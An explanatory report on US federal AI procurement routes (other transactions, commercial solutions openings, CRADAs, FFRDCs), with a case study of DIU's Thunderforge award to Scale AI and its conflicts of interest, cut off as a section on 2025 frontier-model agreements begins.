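# How US agencies obtain AI through research centers, cooperative research agreements, other transactions and commercial solutions openings

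## The four arrangements and how each differs from an ordinary federal contract

The US government normally buys goods and services through contracts that follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which sets rules on competition, pricing, audits and standard clauses. Agencies get much of their artificial intelligence in other ways. The Department of Defense, which has also used the title Department of War since 2025, signs other transaction agreements, which are binding deals outside the FAR whose terms the two sides mostly negotiate from scratch. It often chooses companies for these deals through a commercial solutions opening, which describes a problem broadly and invites companies to compete with short proposals. Federal laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which they share staff, facilities or know-how with a partner but pay it no federal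 money. Agencies also rely on federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which contractors run for a sponsoring agency over the long term.

The companies that build the leading AI models sell mainly to private customers, and few of them want to keep separate accounts for government work. Supporters of the flexible arrangements argue that agencies would otherwise get the technology late or not at all. Critics worry about losing insight into costs, a clear record of who does the work, and a way for outsiders to challenge decisions. The government gives up much more under some of the four arrangements than under others, and for commercial software it gives up less than a simple comparison with the FAR suggests.

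### What an ordinary contract provides

In a typical FAR competition, an agency publishes a request for proposals, scores the proposals against announced criteria, and restricts its conversations with bidders while it chooses. A losing bidder can protest to the agency, to the Court of Federal Claims, or to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress and decides many contract protests. A timely protest at GAO usually halts the work until GAO rules, so even a weak protest can delay the work by months.

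The pricing rules matter most when there is little competition. On a large negotiated contract with no rival bids to set the price, the contractor must give the government its cost or pricing data and certify them. Congress raised the threshold for this requirement from $2.5 million to $10 million for defense contracts signed after June 30, 2026, according to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Contractors with enough work of certain types must also follow the Cost Accounting Standards, a uniform method of calculating and assigning costs that helps auditors catch overpayment.

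Standard clauses also let the government end a FAR contract on its own decision, a right the contractor generally lacks. According to defense officials cited in GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), some agreements outside the FAR let the company withdraw without the government's consent.

A purchase of commercial software under the FAR carries fewer of these protections. Certified cost data and the Cost Accounting Standards do not apply to commercial products, on the theory that the market has already tested the price. An April 2025 executive order also directed agencies to remove from the FAR anything neither required by statute nor essential to sound procurement, and the Department of Defense has been replacing parts of its own supplement to match. For an AI company's existing product, the fair comparison is therefore often with a slimmed-down commercial contract, rather than with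 the full set of requirements for a new missile, which would never have applied.

### Other transaction agreements

An "other transaction" is an agreement other than a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement, and the parties draft it from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". In 1989 Congress gave DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, temporary power to sign such agreements for research projects. Congress later made the power permanent, extended it to the whole Department of Defense and added prototypes and production.

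Prototype agreements are the kind that bear most on AI. Their legal basis is the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, which is section 4022 of title 10. "Prototype" has a wider meaning there than in everyday speech. It takes in a pilot, a novel use of commercial technology for defense purposes, agile development work and even a business process, so a trial of an existing AI model on military staff work can qualify. Officials may sign only if at least one of four conditions holds:

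- At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
- Every significant participant outside the federal government is a small business or a nontraditional defense contractor.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least one third of the project's total cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement, either because it needs an innovative business arrangement that a contract could not accommodate or because it could expand the supply base in a way that a contract could not.

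These are alternatives, so a project that meets the first does not require cost sharing. In fiscal years 2021 through 2024, agreements that reported significant participation by a nontraditional contractor, which meets the first condition, accounted for about 94 percent of the department's spending commitments through prototype and production agreements.

When an agency relies on cost sharing, the one third applies to the total, including the company's own money, so the company side pays at least $30 million of a $90 million project. Costs from before the agreement took effect count only if the company incurred them during negotiations and the responsible official accepts them in writing. The Army used the cost-sharing condition for its Precision Strike Missile, on which it works with a traditional defense contractor.

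Larger projects need higher-level approval. If the department expects to pay more than $100 million and up to $500 million, including all options, the head of the contracting activity (the official in charge of a buying organization) must find in writing that one of the four conditions will be met and that the authority is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the senior procurement executive must find that the authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and the congressional defense committees must receive written notice at least 30 days ahead. At DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, the director makes either finding. None of these officials can delegate the decision. Congress moved the approvals down a level in December 2024; until then, an under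 secretary had to approve anything above $500 million. The December 2025 defense act did not change the thresholds, and they were still the same in the U.S. Code in September 2026.

Some of the ordinary protections still apply. Officials must use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable". Federal procurement-ethics law, which forbids leaks of bid information and restricts job talks between bidders and the officials who handle awards, applies as it would to a contract. The FAR's rules on organizational conflicts of interest, which arise when an organization's other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage, do not apply automatically, so an official who wants that protection has to negotiate it into the agreement.

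Companies also have narrower rights to protest an other transaction than an ordinary federal contract. GAO will generally hear only the complaint that an agency had no right to use an other transaction, and judges of the Court of Federal Claims have disagreed about the extent of their jurisdiction. These limits can matter beyond the prototype, because a company that won its agreement competitively and completed the work can receive a larger production award without a new competition.

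### Why Microsoft counts as nontraditional

Two of the four conditions depend on who counts as a "nontraditional defense contractor". The term can include large, established companies, although it suggests a startup. In GAO's list of the ten largest recipients of other-transaction money in fiscal years 2021 through 2024, the two companies with that label are Microsoft, which received $1.7 billion, and the drug maker AstraZeneca, which received $1.5 billion. GAO does not explain why Microsoft has the label, but the legal definition makes it easy to understand.

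Under the U.S. Code's *Nontraditional defense contractor*, section 3014 of title 10, an entity qualifies if it is not performing any defense contract or subcontract subject to full coverage under the Cost Accounting Standards, and has not performed one for at least a year before the solicitation. McCarter & English's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that Congress set no size standard, revenue cap, nationality requirement or founding date. Since commercial products are exempt from the Standards, a company can sell commercial software to the military for decades without coming under full coverage. Microsoft's business fits that pattern, which is most likely why it is on the list.

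The category of non-traditional contractor is very wide. Researchers at George Mason University estimated in 2025 that only 7.5 percent of the defense industrial base could not qualify, according to Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025). Late that year Congress dropped a Senate provision that would have widened the definition further, as Washington Technology reported in *Expanded 'non-traditional' contractor definition dropped from final NDAA* (2025). But Congress still enlarged the category by ordering regulators to raise the threshold for full coverage from $50 million to $100 million. Fewer contracts exceed the higher threshold, so fewer companies count as traditional.

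The same act narrowed the gap between FAR contracts and the alternatives. According to Briefing Papers, section 1826 exempts nontraditional contractors from certified cost data, the FAR's cost principles and several business-system requirements, even on ordinary defense contracts. The head of a contracting activity can waive the exemption in writing, but the department must then notify Congress within 60 days. AI companies that avoided FAR contracts because of the accounting burden now have much less reason to do so, which weakens one of the main arguments for other transaction agreements. Those agreements still offer the freedom to negotiate intellectual property and other terms.

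### When GAO can examine the records

A prototype agreement that provides for total payments of more than $5 million must include a clause letting the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine the records of any party to the agreement and anyone else who helps perform it. GAO decides whether to use this right, which expires three years after the final payment.

The exceptions to the GAO access requirement favor newcomers. The requirement does not apply to a company that signed no other agreement giving a government body audit access in the preceding year. If a company's only government agreements in that year were other transactions or cooperative agreements, GAO can see only the types of record that could be inspected under those agreements. The head of the contracting activity can also waive the requirement as contrary to the public interest, after sending Congress and GAO the reasons.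 A young AI company could therefore sign a first agreement worth $50 million without having to give GAO access to its records, while an established supplier on the same project would have to give it.

This clause covers only GAO. The agreements officer negotiates what the department's own auditors may see, and one official told GAO that it is easier to bring those auditors in under a FAR contract.

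### Commercial solutions openings

An agency uses a commercial solutions opening to choose who gets the work. It then needs one of two legal instruments to pay the winner.

DIU pioneered the commercial solutions opening and uses it to award prototype agreements. The opening supplies the competition that section 4022 calls for, and the resulting agreement has the same protections as any other prototype agreement. An opening can instead lead to a FAR contract under section 3458 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority to Acquire Innovative Commercial Products and Commercial Services*. Officials then issue a general solicitation and choose among the proposals after a peer, technical or operational review, and Congress treats this process as a competitive procedure. The contract must be fixed-price. The law also treats whatever the department buys this way as commercial, so the requirement for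 certified cost data doesn't apply here either. Losing bidders keep the ordinary right to protest.

Congress removed two limits from section 3458 in December 2025. Before then, the section covered only "innovative" products and services, and a senior official had to find in writing that a contract above $100 million would meet mission needs before the department could award it. The department must still notify the congressional defense committees of any award above $100 million within 45 days after making it.

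### Cooperative research and development agreements

Congress created the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) in 1986 to move federal research into industry. Under section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, a federal laboratory may contribute personnel, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property and other resources. The partner may contribute any of these as well as money. The laboratory can accept the partner's money and use it to hire staff, but cannot pay the partner.

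A CRADA is not a procurement contract because the government buys nothing, so the FAR's rules on competition, pricing and protests do not apply. The laboratory's director chooses the partners, but must give special consideration to small businesses and preference to US-based business units that agree to manufacture any resulting products substantially in the United States.

A partner is not paid, but it gets help from government scientists. It also gets the option of an exclusive license to inventions that laboratory employees make under the agreement, for a field of use that the parties agree on in advance. The partner can keep title to its own employees' inventions, normally in exchange for giving the government a license to use them.

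The confidentiality rules depend on where the information came from. The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the partner, and this ban has no time limit. For up to five years after development, the laboratory may also withhold information from the joint work that would have counted as confidential had it come from the partner. That protection can include exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. Since 2021, agencies have been able to extend it to a total of 30 years for technology, such as nuclear technology, that could reasonably take that long to reach the market. A laboratory that tests a company's AI model under a CRADA could thus lawfully keep commercially sensitive results from the public for years, and Congress left that choice to the government.

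Outside checks on CRADAs are light. Each agency must keep a record of its CRADAs, but section 3710a does not require it to publish the agreements. Agencies must also review whether their conduct rules cover likely conflicts of interest, such as a former employee negotiating an agreement with the agency. Where a contractor operates the laboratory, the sponsoring agency has 30 days to approve the proposed agreement, ask for changes or reject it, unless it waives the review.

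### Federally funded research and development centers

FFRDCs work within the FAR. An agency sets one up to meet a long-term research need that its own staff and ordinary contractors can't meet as effectively, and pays a contractor to run it. The contractor can hire and pay staff more freely than the civil service can, which has been part of the appeal since the first centers grew out of the Second World War.

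Gallo (2026) explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, that a center may see sensitive government data and other suppliers' proprietary data, well beyond what a normal contractor sees. In return, it must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its activities fully to its sponsor. It also may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. A software company that would never show its code to a rival therefore has some reason to show it to a center that cannot bid against it. But the ban on competing does not extend to the center's parent organization or the parent's other subsidiaries, so the company's protection depends partly on how well the center keeps its data from them.

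A research center's contract differs from an ordinary federal contract mainly in that it is not regularly opened to competition. The sponsor can renew it after a review, for up to five years at a time, and some contracts last for decades. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same one since 1964. The FAR encourages long relationships because they help a center keep expert staff who know the agency's problems. Members of Congress have questioned the noncompetitive awards and whether some centers have drifted into work that private firms could do.

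In February 2026, 12 agencies sponsored or co-sponsored 41 federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), 16 of them under the Department of Energy and 10 under the Department of Defense. Federal support for research and development at the centers totaled over $31 billion in fiscal 2024, or 17 percent of all federally funded research and development. The arrangements overlap, since a national laboratory can be an FFRDC and also sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with AI companies.

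### Spending and the policy push

The Department of Defense's obligations, or legal commitments to pay, through prototype and production agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to nearly $17 billion in fiscal 2021, partly because of $3.4 billion in Army spending on the COVID-19 response. They fell to about $12 billion the next year, then rose to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. GAO's totals exclude research agreements and cover missiles, satellites and vaccines as well as software, with no separate figure for AI.

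Prototype agreements accounted for 90 percent of the money from fiscal 2021 through 2024. About half of that spending went through consortia, membership groups whose managers handle paperwork for the government and pass most of the money on to members. The department often does not know who does the work. In 395 of 2,431 consortium records from fiscal 2023 and 2024, officials had entered the manager's name instead of the name of the company doing the work. The department also does not know how much of the $59 billion it committed to agreements with significant nontraditional participation reached nontraditional contractors, which makes it hard to tell whether the agreements achieve one of their main purposes.

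Congress has favored other transactions for years, and in 2017 it told the Secretary of Defense to establish a preference for them in science, technology and prototyping programs. On March 6, 2025, the Secretary went much further and made them the default for programs on the software acquisition pathway, the department's procedure for delivering software quickly and in increments. On April 9 President Trump signed an executive order covering defense acquisition generally. *Acquiring Commercial Solutions*, a guide from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several FFRDCs, summarizes the order as setting a first preference for commercial solutions and a general preference for other transactions.

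The evidence that other transactions are faster comes mostly from officials' experience. One official told GAO that proposals arrive three to six months after a FAR solicitation and one to two months after one for an other transaction. The Space Force estimated that a streamlined selection with oral presentations cut two to three months from a process it had expected to take five months. Nobody ran the same purchase both ways, and award times across the programs GAO studied ranged from about one to 16 months. In its guide, the department calls it a myth that other transactions are always faster, since every term is open to negotiation.

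Of 18 weapon programs that began with prototype agreements, ten had switched or planned to switch to standard FAR contracts for production, chiefly for the protections and the information about costs. One official who had run a production agreement thought the government would have got a better deal under the FAR. These programs are a poor guide to AI, because the department has mostly used production agreements for software and adapted commercial products, which officials considered better candidates than complex new weapons. For software, a shortage of experienced staff could be the bigger constraint. Without default clauses, the government's protection depends on the judgment of individual agreements officers, and one part of the department has already turned down requests for production agreements because it had too few officers.

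Civilian agencies have separate authority to sign other transactions. NASA has had it since Congress created the agency in 1958, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has had its own since 2001. Congress also let the Secretary of Homeland Security use the authority in section 4022 for a pilot program. In April 2026, the U.S. Code's *Research and development projects* still listed September 30, 2024 as the program's end date.

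### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who pays whom | Protections it keeps | Protections it drops or weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreement (a type of other transaction agreement) | 10 U.S.C. 4022 | Government pays the company; non-federal sources pay at least a third if the project relies on cost sharing | Competition where practicable; procurement-ethics law; GAO access above $5 million, with exceptions | FAR clauses, cost rules and conflict rules unless negotiated; most protest rights |
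| Commercial solutions opening | 10 U.S.C. 3458 for a FAR contract; 4022 for a prototype agreement | Government pays the winner | Competition; fixed price and protest rights under 3458 | Certified cost data; under 4022, the same losses as any prototype agreement |
| CRADA | 15 U.S.C. 3710a | Partner may pay the laboratory; laboratory never pays the partner | Agency conduct rules; agency review of contractor-run laboratories, unless waived | FAR competition, pricing and protests; public access to some results for 5 years, or up to 30 |
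| FFRDC | FAR 35.017 | Sponsoring agency pays the contractor that runs the center | FAR terms; strict conflict rules; disclosure to the sponsor | Regular competition for the work |

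## Scale AI and the Thunderforge planning software: buying through a commercial solutions opening

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a project to build AI software for the staffs who write US war plans. Scale, a San Francisco company, became known for preparing training data for AI models and now also builds and tests AI systems. DIU selected it through a commercial solutions opening, a process that has few initial requirements for companies and leaves most terms to later negotiation. The choice raised a question about conflicts of interest, because Scale was already helping the Pentagon build tests for the same kind of AI.

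### From a broad problem to a signed agreement

DIU runs its competitions under one standing solicitation. The current version, the Defense Innovation Unit's *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026), took effect on March 13, 2026. Thunderforge went through the previous version, from March 2020, but the current one has the same three phases and suggested page limits that GAO described in *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), a review finished a year before DIU amended the solicitation.

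A competition starts when a military organization brings DIU a problem. DIU checks that a commercial market exists for a solution, then posts a notice called an area of interest. The notice is broad so that companies can propose solutions DIU had not considered. The companies then go through three phases, generally at their own expense.

| Phase | What the company provides | What DIU considers |
|---|---|---|
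| Solution brief | About five pages or 15 slides on the technology and the company | Relevance to the problem; whether the approach is unusual or innovative for government, and compelling; technical merit and feasibility |
| Pitch | A presentation, in person or online, with a rough price, a schedule and any limits on the government's use of the company's intellectual property | Relevance; technical merit and feasibility; the company's viability; innovation; rough price; schedule; the effect of the intellectual property limits |
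| Full proposal | A technical plan with a statement of work, and a total price with supporting information | The technical plan, which DIU's specialists assess; whether the price is fair and reasonable; whether the project meets the legal conditions for a prototype agreement |

The brief has to describe the company's fundraising or sales, but viability becomes a criterion only at the pitch. DIU can therefore consider a startup's technology before judging its finances. After the pitch, DIU can invite a full proposal, turn the company down, or say that it is interested but has no money for the idea. In that last case, DIU can still invite a proposal within 180 days of the pitch.

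The third phase is largely a negotiation. Companies can discuss the proposal with officials while writing it and can offer their own software license terms. DIU is willing to adopt customary industry terms where they are legal and meet the government's needs, though it warns that it cannot accept some. A company might support its price with a commercial price list. An agreements officer then settles the terms, including payments, and only that officer can bind the government. The work should generally take no more than 24 months.

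### Judging each proposal on its own merit

DIU evaluates each brief and pitch on how well it addresses the problem, without comparing it to rival submissions. In an ordinary federal competition, officials commonly compare the bids and explain why the winner offers the best value. Because DIU's officials do not have to rank submissions, they can choose several different approaches to one problem, or none.

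A commercial solutions opening suits problems for which nobody knows the best solution in advance. One project GAO reviewed, to connect government and commercial satellite networks, drew 132 proposals and led to nine agreements. DIU could fund only eight at first and added to them as the work went on. Another project used commercial data and AI to detect interference with satellite navigation. Its three agreements paid for different prototypes because the military customers had different needs, so a single ranking of the proposals would have made little sense.

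But DIU cannot fund every good idea. In fiscal 2024 it posted 27 solicitations, received 2,436 proposals (about 90 per solicitation) and made 81 awards. DIU reserves the right not to invite a company to pitch even if the company's brief has merit. The solicitation sets no detailed rule for choosing among companies that all meet the criteria, but it allows DIU to favor those that would do more for its mission. That mission is to speed up the adoption of commercial technology, transform the department's capabilities and strengthen the industrial base for national security. Officials weigh it even when the individual notice does not mention it.

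A rejected company would therefore have trouble showing that DIU treated it worse than a rival, since DIU never had to compare the two in writing. The limits on protests against other transactions make such a challenge even harder. Separate evaluation could also make conflicts of interest easier to miss, because officials who read each brief alone are not prompted to ask whether one of two similar bidders has fewer outside ties.

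### What the solicitation leaves to the individual notice and agreement

The standing solicitation repeats the statutory rules on procurement ethics and GAO access to records, and adds protections for the selection process. People outside the government may help evaluate submissions but must sign nondisclosure agreements. Support contractors who handle submissions may not perform technical research that DIU sponsors, which keeps them from advising on work they might want for themselves.

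These rules mostly cover officials and their advisers. No clause requires a company competing for an award to disclose or resolve conflicts with its other business, such as a contract to write government tests or an investor that sells similar products. The document also does not require anyone to test an AI system independently before an award or production.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) can add such terms later. It can include extra technical criteria in an individual notice or request a demonstration, and its notice for Space Force software sets objectives for each phase of the prototype. The agreements officer can also negotiate duties on conflicts and testing. This lets DIU fit the terms to the risk, since a trial of office software does not need the same testing as a tool for war planning. But outsiders cannot tell whether DIU asked for strong terms unless it publishes the agreement.

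The most important decision for testing comes at the end of the prototype, when the program manager and the agreements officer decide in writing whether the company completed it successfully. They can find that it did if the prototype met the key technical goals, satisfied the measures of success in the agreement, or produced a particularly favorable or unexpected result that justifies production. They can also approve one part of a project for production while the rest continues.

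Success allows a follow-on production award. In 2018, GAO upheld a protest over one such award, to a company called REAN Cloud. The third ground for declaring success helps when a trial turns up a valuable use that nobody planned for. It could also let officials move software into production after the software missed the measures both sides had agreed on. None of the three grounds requires an independent tester to agree.

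### What DIU wanted and what Scale was to deliver

DIU posted the Thunderforge notice on August 23, 2024, and gave companies two weeks to reply, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. DIU wanted generative AI to help staffs digest large amounts of information, find patterns in it, and draft operations plans and orders. The software also had to simulate how an adversary might respond to different courses of action and compare the advantages and risks of each course. Staff had to be able to review and change its output, and the software had to adapt to places with poor or disrupted communications.

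Companies needed experience with classified networks and staff with high-level security clearances. DIU gave preference to those with products already running at Impact Level 6, the department's security level for cloud systems that hold secret information, or higher. The preference made sense for software that would handle war plans, but it favored companies with existing classified business, even though DIU aims to attract newcomers. Companies without that experience could apply with a partner. As DefenseScoop's *DIU wants to buy generative AI tech for Thunderforge initiative* reported, DIU also warned in the notice that a follow-on production award could be much larger than the prototype award.

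DIU announced the award on March 5, 2025, 180 days after the deadline for briefs. Douglas Beck, then DIU's director, confirmed the procedure to a House subcommittee that May. *Prepared Remarks by Douglas A. Beck* (2025), which has the wrong year on its cover, states that "the Thunderforge CSO awarded a prototype contract". Beck used "contract" loosely, since the award was a prototype agreement.

Scale leads a team that includes Microsoft and Anduril, a defense technology company. According to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Microsoft supplies large language models, and Anduril connects Scale's language model technology to Lattice, Anduril's modeling and simulation software. Scale also supplies AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported that Scale and DIU had not named the other subcontractors.

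The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters responsible for US forces in those regions. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) listed planned uses including campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. If the software met expectations, DIU planned to offer it to the other combatant commands.

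The price is not public. Scale refused to give it to The Washington Times (2025), and DIU did not answer the newspaper's question. OODA Loop's *Scale AI announces multimillion-dollar defense deal* gives only a rough amount in its title. Without a figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement exceeded the $5 million threshold for GAO access or was large enough to need a senior official's approval.

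### What Scale has reported since the award

Beck told Congress that DIU would demonstrate Thunderforge at major exercises with both commands. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) reports that testing was under way at both commands by January 2026 and still describes the software as a prototype.

As the paper describes it, a planner asks a question in ordinary language, and agents send it to military simulation models, collect the results and write them up. Other agents can then change some assumptions and run the simulation again. One of the first models Scale connected was SAFE-SiM, a program from DARPA that simulates missions from the seafloor to space faster than real time. Specialists usually have to run models like this, and some runs take days, so planners often skip the modeling in a crisis. If agents can run the models reliably, staffs could test many more options before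 a commander has to decide.

Scale's description also shifts the project's emphasis. DIU's notice asked for draft plans and orders, among other things. Scale now says that language models can already speed up paperwork, so the main aim is to help with work that takes more expertise, such as developing courses of action. This makes testing more important, because an officer can check a summary against the original document but can't easily check a recommendation that rests on thousands of simulated battles.

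When Scale won the award, it promised that the software would always be under human oversight. In a 2026 paper, Scale argues that agentic planning should move commanders from approving every action to supervising the system and deciding between larger options. People would still make the final choice, but they would see less of the work that led to it.

The most specific claim about performance appeared in the fall of 2026 in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an eBook advertisement that promises to cut strategic and operational planning time by 36 percent. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense item about the same eBook, attributes the figure to independent tests by a leading defense research organization, which it does not name. In its narrower account, planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with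 work of equal or better quality.

The test used control groups and measured quality, so it is better evidence than a testimonial. But it covered mission analysis, which is only one of the seven steps in the military's planning process, so the result does not support a claim about planning as a whole. Neither account gives the number of teams, the difficulty of the task or the way the testers scored quality. The result also does not show how often the software makes serious mistakes or how well staff catch them. Scale's own eBook lists excessive trust in automation and manipulation by an adversary among the risks that commands have to manage.

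### Scale's other work for the government and the AI industry

Scale was an established government supplier by the time it won Thunderforge. According to the Mack Institute at the Wharton School, Scale received a $250 million blanket purchase agreement in 2022, which set terms for repeated orders. In August 2025 the Army Research Laboratory signed a contract with Scale that HigherGov (2025), a contracting database, lists at $99.5 million. The laboratory also used a commercial solutions opening, but it awarded a contract for repeated orders instead of a prototype agreement.

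In February 2024, Scale AI (2024) announced that it would also help the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) test and evaluate large language models. The work included building benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 without changing its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

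In February 2025, Scale reached an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to evaluate models as an outside tester. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year, and in 2026 Scale described itself as one of CAISI's evaluation partners.

Many of Scale's private customers make the models that governments want to test. OODA Loop lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta among the companies that have bought Scale's training data. In June 2025, three months after the Thunderforge announcement, Meta bought a 49 percent nonvoting stake in Scale for about $14.3 billion. It also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work. DIU chose Scale before Meta bought its stake, so DIU could only have dealt with the change through a term in the agreement or a later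 negotiation.

### Three kinds of conflict of interest

Under federal contracting rules, a company's other business can create an organizational conflict of interest in three ways. The company's judgment may be biased because the government has asked it to assess something in which it has a stake. One government job may give it nonpublic information that helps it win another. Or it may write the rules for a competition it later enters, for example by drafting the requirements or the tests. A conflict can exist even if the company behaves well, because the rules are meant to prevent harm.

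**Biased judgment** is the concern with the most support in Scale's case. *DIU Taps Scale AI for Thunderforge Program to Accelerate DOD-Wide AI Use* (Smith, 2025) reports that Scale supplies both the agents and the testing and evaluation for Thunderforge. Every developer should test its own product, but it would be a problem if officials relied mainly on Scale's results to decide whether the prototype succeeded, because a favorable decision could bring Scale a much larger production award. The unnamed research organization's tests may have given the government a second opinion, but neither DIU nor Scale has said publicly what role those tests played in the government's decisions.

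Scale has a similar conflict when it evaluates other companies' models. Meta is its largest shareholder, and Scale sells to several of Meta's competitors, so it could have reasons to be generous or harsh, depending on the model. There is no public evidence that it has skewed a result for any of these companies. Scale's stake in Meta's success is also indirect, since it doesn't own part of Meta, but it has obvious reasons to keep its largest shareholder happy.

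**Unequal access to information** is possible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Scale began working on CDAO's tests six months before DIU posted the Thunderforge notice, and may have learned what the military wanted from language models before its rivals did. General experience of this kind does not usually count as a conflict, because the rules cover specific nonpublic information that gives a company an unfair advantage. No public evidence suggests that Scale had such information about Thunderforge. Its knowledge of test questions is a more practical concern. A company that helps write a benchmark and also sells training data could include the answers in that data, even by accident, inflating the scores of models trained on it.

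**Writing the rules** is also possible but unproven. Scale helped build Pentagon benchmarks for language models, and Thunderforge uses language models. If DIU judged the prototype with those benchmarks, Scale would have helped create the test for its own product. But the measures of success for Thunderforge are not public, and there is no evidence that Scale helped draft the notice. Scale's eBook gives military commands criteria for choosing an AI partner, which is ordinary marketing unless officials adopt them for a purchase.

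The think-tank report *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, which CDAO paid for, is a less direct case. It recommends more experiments and computing power for AI agents in military staffs. Its web page lists Jensen and Strohmeyer and describes Strohmeyer as a director at Scale, though he may have taken that job after the work was finished. Such advice can increase demand for what Scale sells, but it does not set the terms of a competition.

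### Safeguards and the case for using Scale anyway

Scale says it evaluates its planning agents throughout their life, using simulated attacks and tests based on realistic scenarios. It also says it must follow CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit and DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines, which have worksheets for planning, development and deployment. The worksheets could catch a poorly defined task or a missing safety check, but they do less to address conflicts of interest if the company supplies most of the answers and nobody else repeats its tests. Scale's own paper argues that trust in AI agents should rest on independent verification, and warns that a model's explanation of its reasoning can hide errors. After the Meta deal, Scale said it remained an independent company and would keep protecting its customers' data.

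Another good practical argument for using a company like Scale as a tester is that people who build AI systems know how they fail, and the government has struggled to hire enough of them. If it banned every evaluator with customers in the AI industry, it would have far fewer experts to choose from. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* cites the Pentagon's work with Scale as an example of a public-private testing initiative, and argues that the department should make benchmarking a formal part of its testing.

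The government could keep that expertise and still give the final test to someone else. Scale's paper describes a case from 2020 in which CDAO's predecessor tested image recognition software for guarding military sites. The software matched or beat human guards in bright daylight and full darkness but did much worse at dawn and dusk, a weakness that an average score could have hidden. The office advised sites to halve their security staff only when the software worked well, and to return to full staffing, or even switch the software off, at dawn, at dusk and in bad weather. In an equivalent test of Thunderforge, testers would look for the types of crisis or missing data that lead the agents to recommend a bad plan, and would report to the commands that use Thunderforge.

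### DIU's results and how it measures them

Beck told Congress that DIU had made 531 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion to 411 companies by spring 2025. More than 91 percent of the companies were nontraditional, 68 percent were small businesses and 32 percent were first-time vendors. These figures are good evidence that the method attracts companies beyond the usual defense suppliers. They also help explain why DIU asks for only five pages at the start, which a small company is more likely to write than a full federal proposal.

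The average award is about $4.5 million. A few large awards probably raise that average, so many agreements are likely to fall below the $5 million threshold for GAO access. That keeps the burden on small companies low but limits what GAO can see of DIU's projects.

DIU's military partners also seem to value the work. From fiscal 2016 through 2023, they supplied more than 90 percent of the money that the department committed to DIU's prototypes, and they drew it from their own budgets. One partner told GAO that it would have had trouble choosing the right company without DIU's knowledge of the industry, because the AI market had changed so much.

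The record on speed is weaker. DIU aims to sign an agreement 60 to 90 days after it receives a proposal. GAO found that 85 percent of awards from fiscal 2016 through 2023 took longer than 90 days, with an average of about 172 days. DIU officials looked into the causes and kept the target, but called it an ideal rather than something they could achieve soon. DIU still tells companies on its website that it often makes awards within 60 to 90 days. If the Thunderforge announcement came soon after the signing, the wait was close to GAO's average. Some large defense purchases take years, so 172 days may still be fast.

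DIU's success rate depends heavily on what one counts. DIU reported to GAO that 51 percent of projects with at least one completed prototype had led to production. That amounted to 62 of the 450 prototype agreements it had signed, or about 14 percent. The 14 percent figure understates DIU's success, because many of the 450 were still running and DIU often funds several prototypes to find one winner. The 51 percent figure leaves out projects that had yet to complete a prototype. Beck put the rate at 56 percent in 2025, counting a completed prototype as a success if it led to a production or service contract with a government body. A contract shows that an agency wanted to buy the product, but not how much people use it or how well it works.

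GAO's main criticism was that DIU could not tell whether it was achieving its larger purpose. Three of DIU's five earlier performance goals, including getting technology to military users, had no consistent targets or deadlines. In 2023 DIU changed its strategy to focus on the military's most urgent needs, and planned to have new measures by February 2024. It still had none in September 2024. By then it had received more than $983 million for the fiscal year, over five times as much as the year before. DIU accepted GAO's recommendations to set measurable goals, collect data on them and use the results in its decisions. GAO did not recommend a measure for the quality of AI testing or for conflicts of interest among the companies DIU selects.

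## The 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

In the summer of 2025 CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, signed prototype agreements with four companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) signed in June, and Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) followed in July. CDAO asked the four companies to find out what their models could do for the military, a much looser task than Scale AI's work on Thunderforge, which was to build a particular planning tool. It also asked them to advise on the department's AI strategy and to forecast the risks of their own products.

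### What a $200 million ceiling commits

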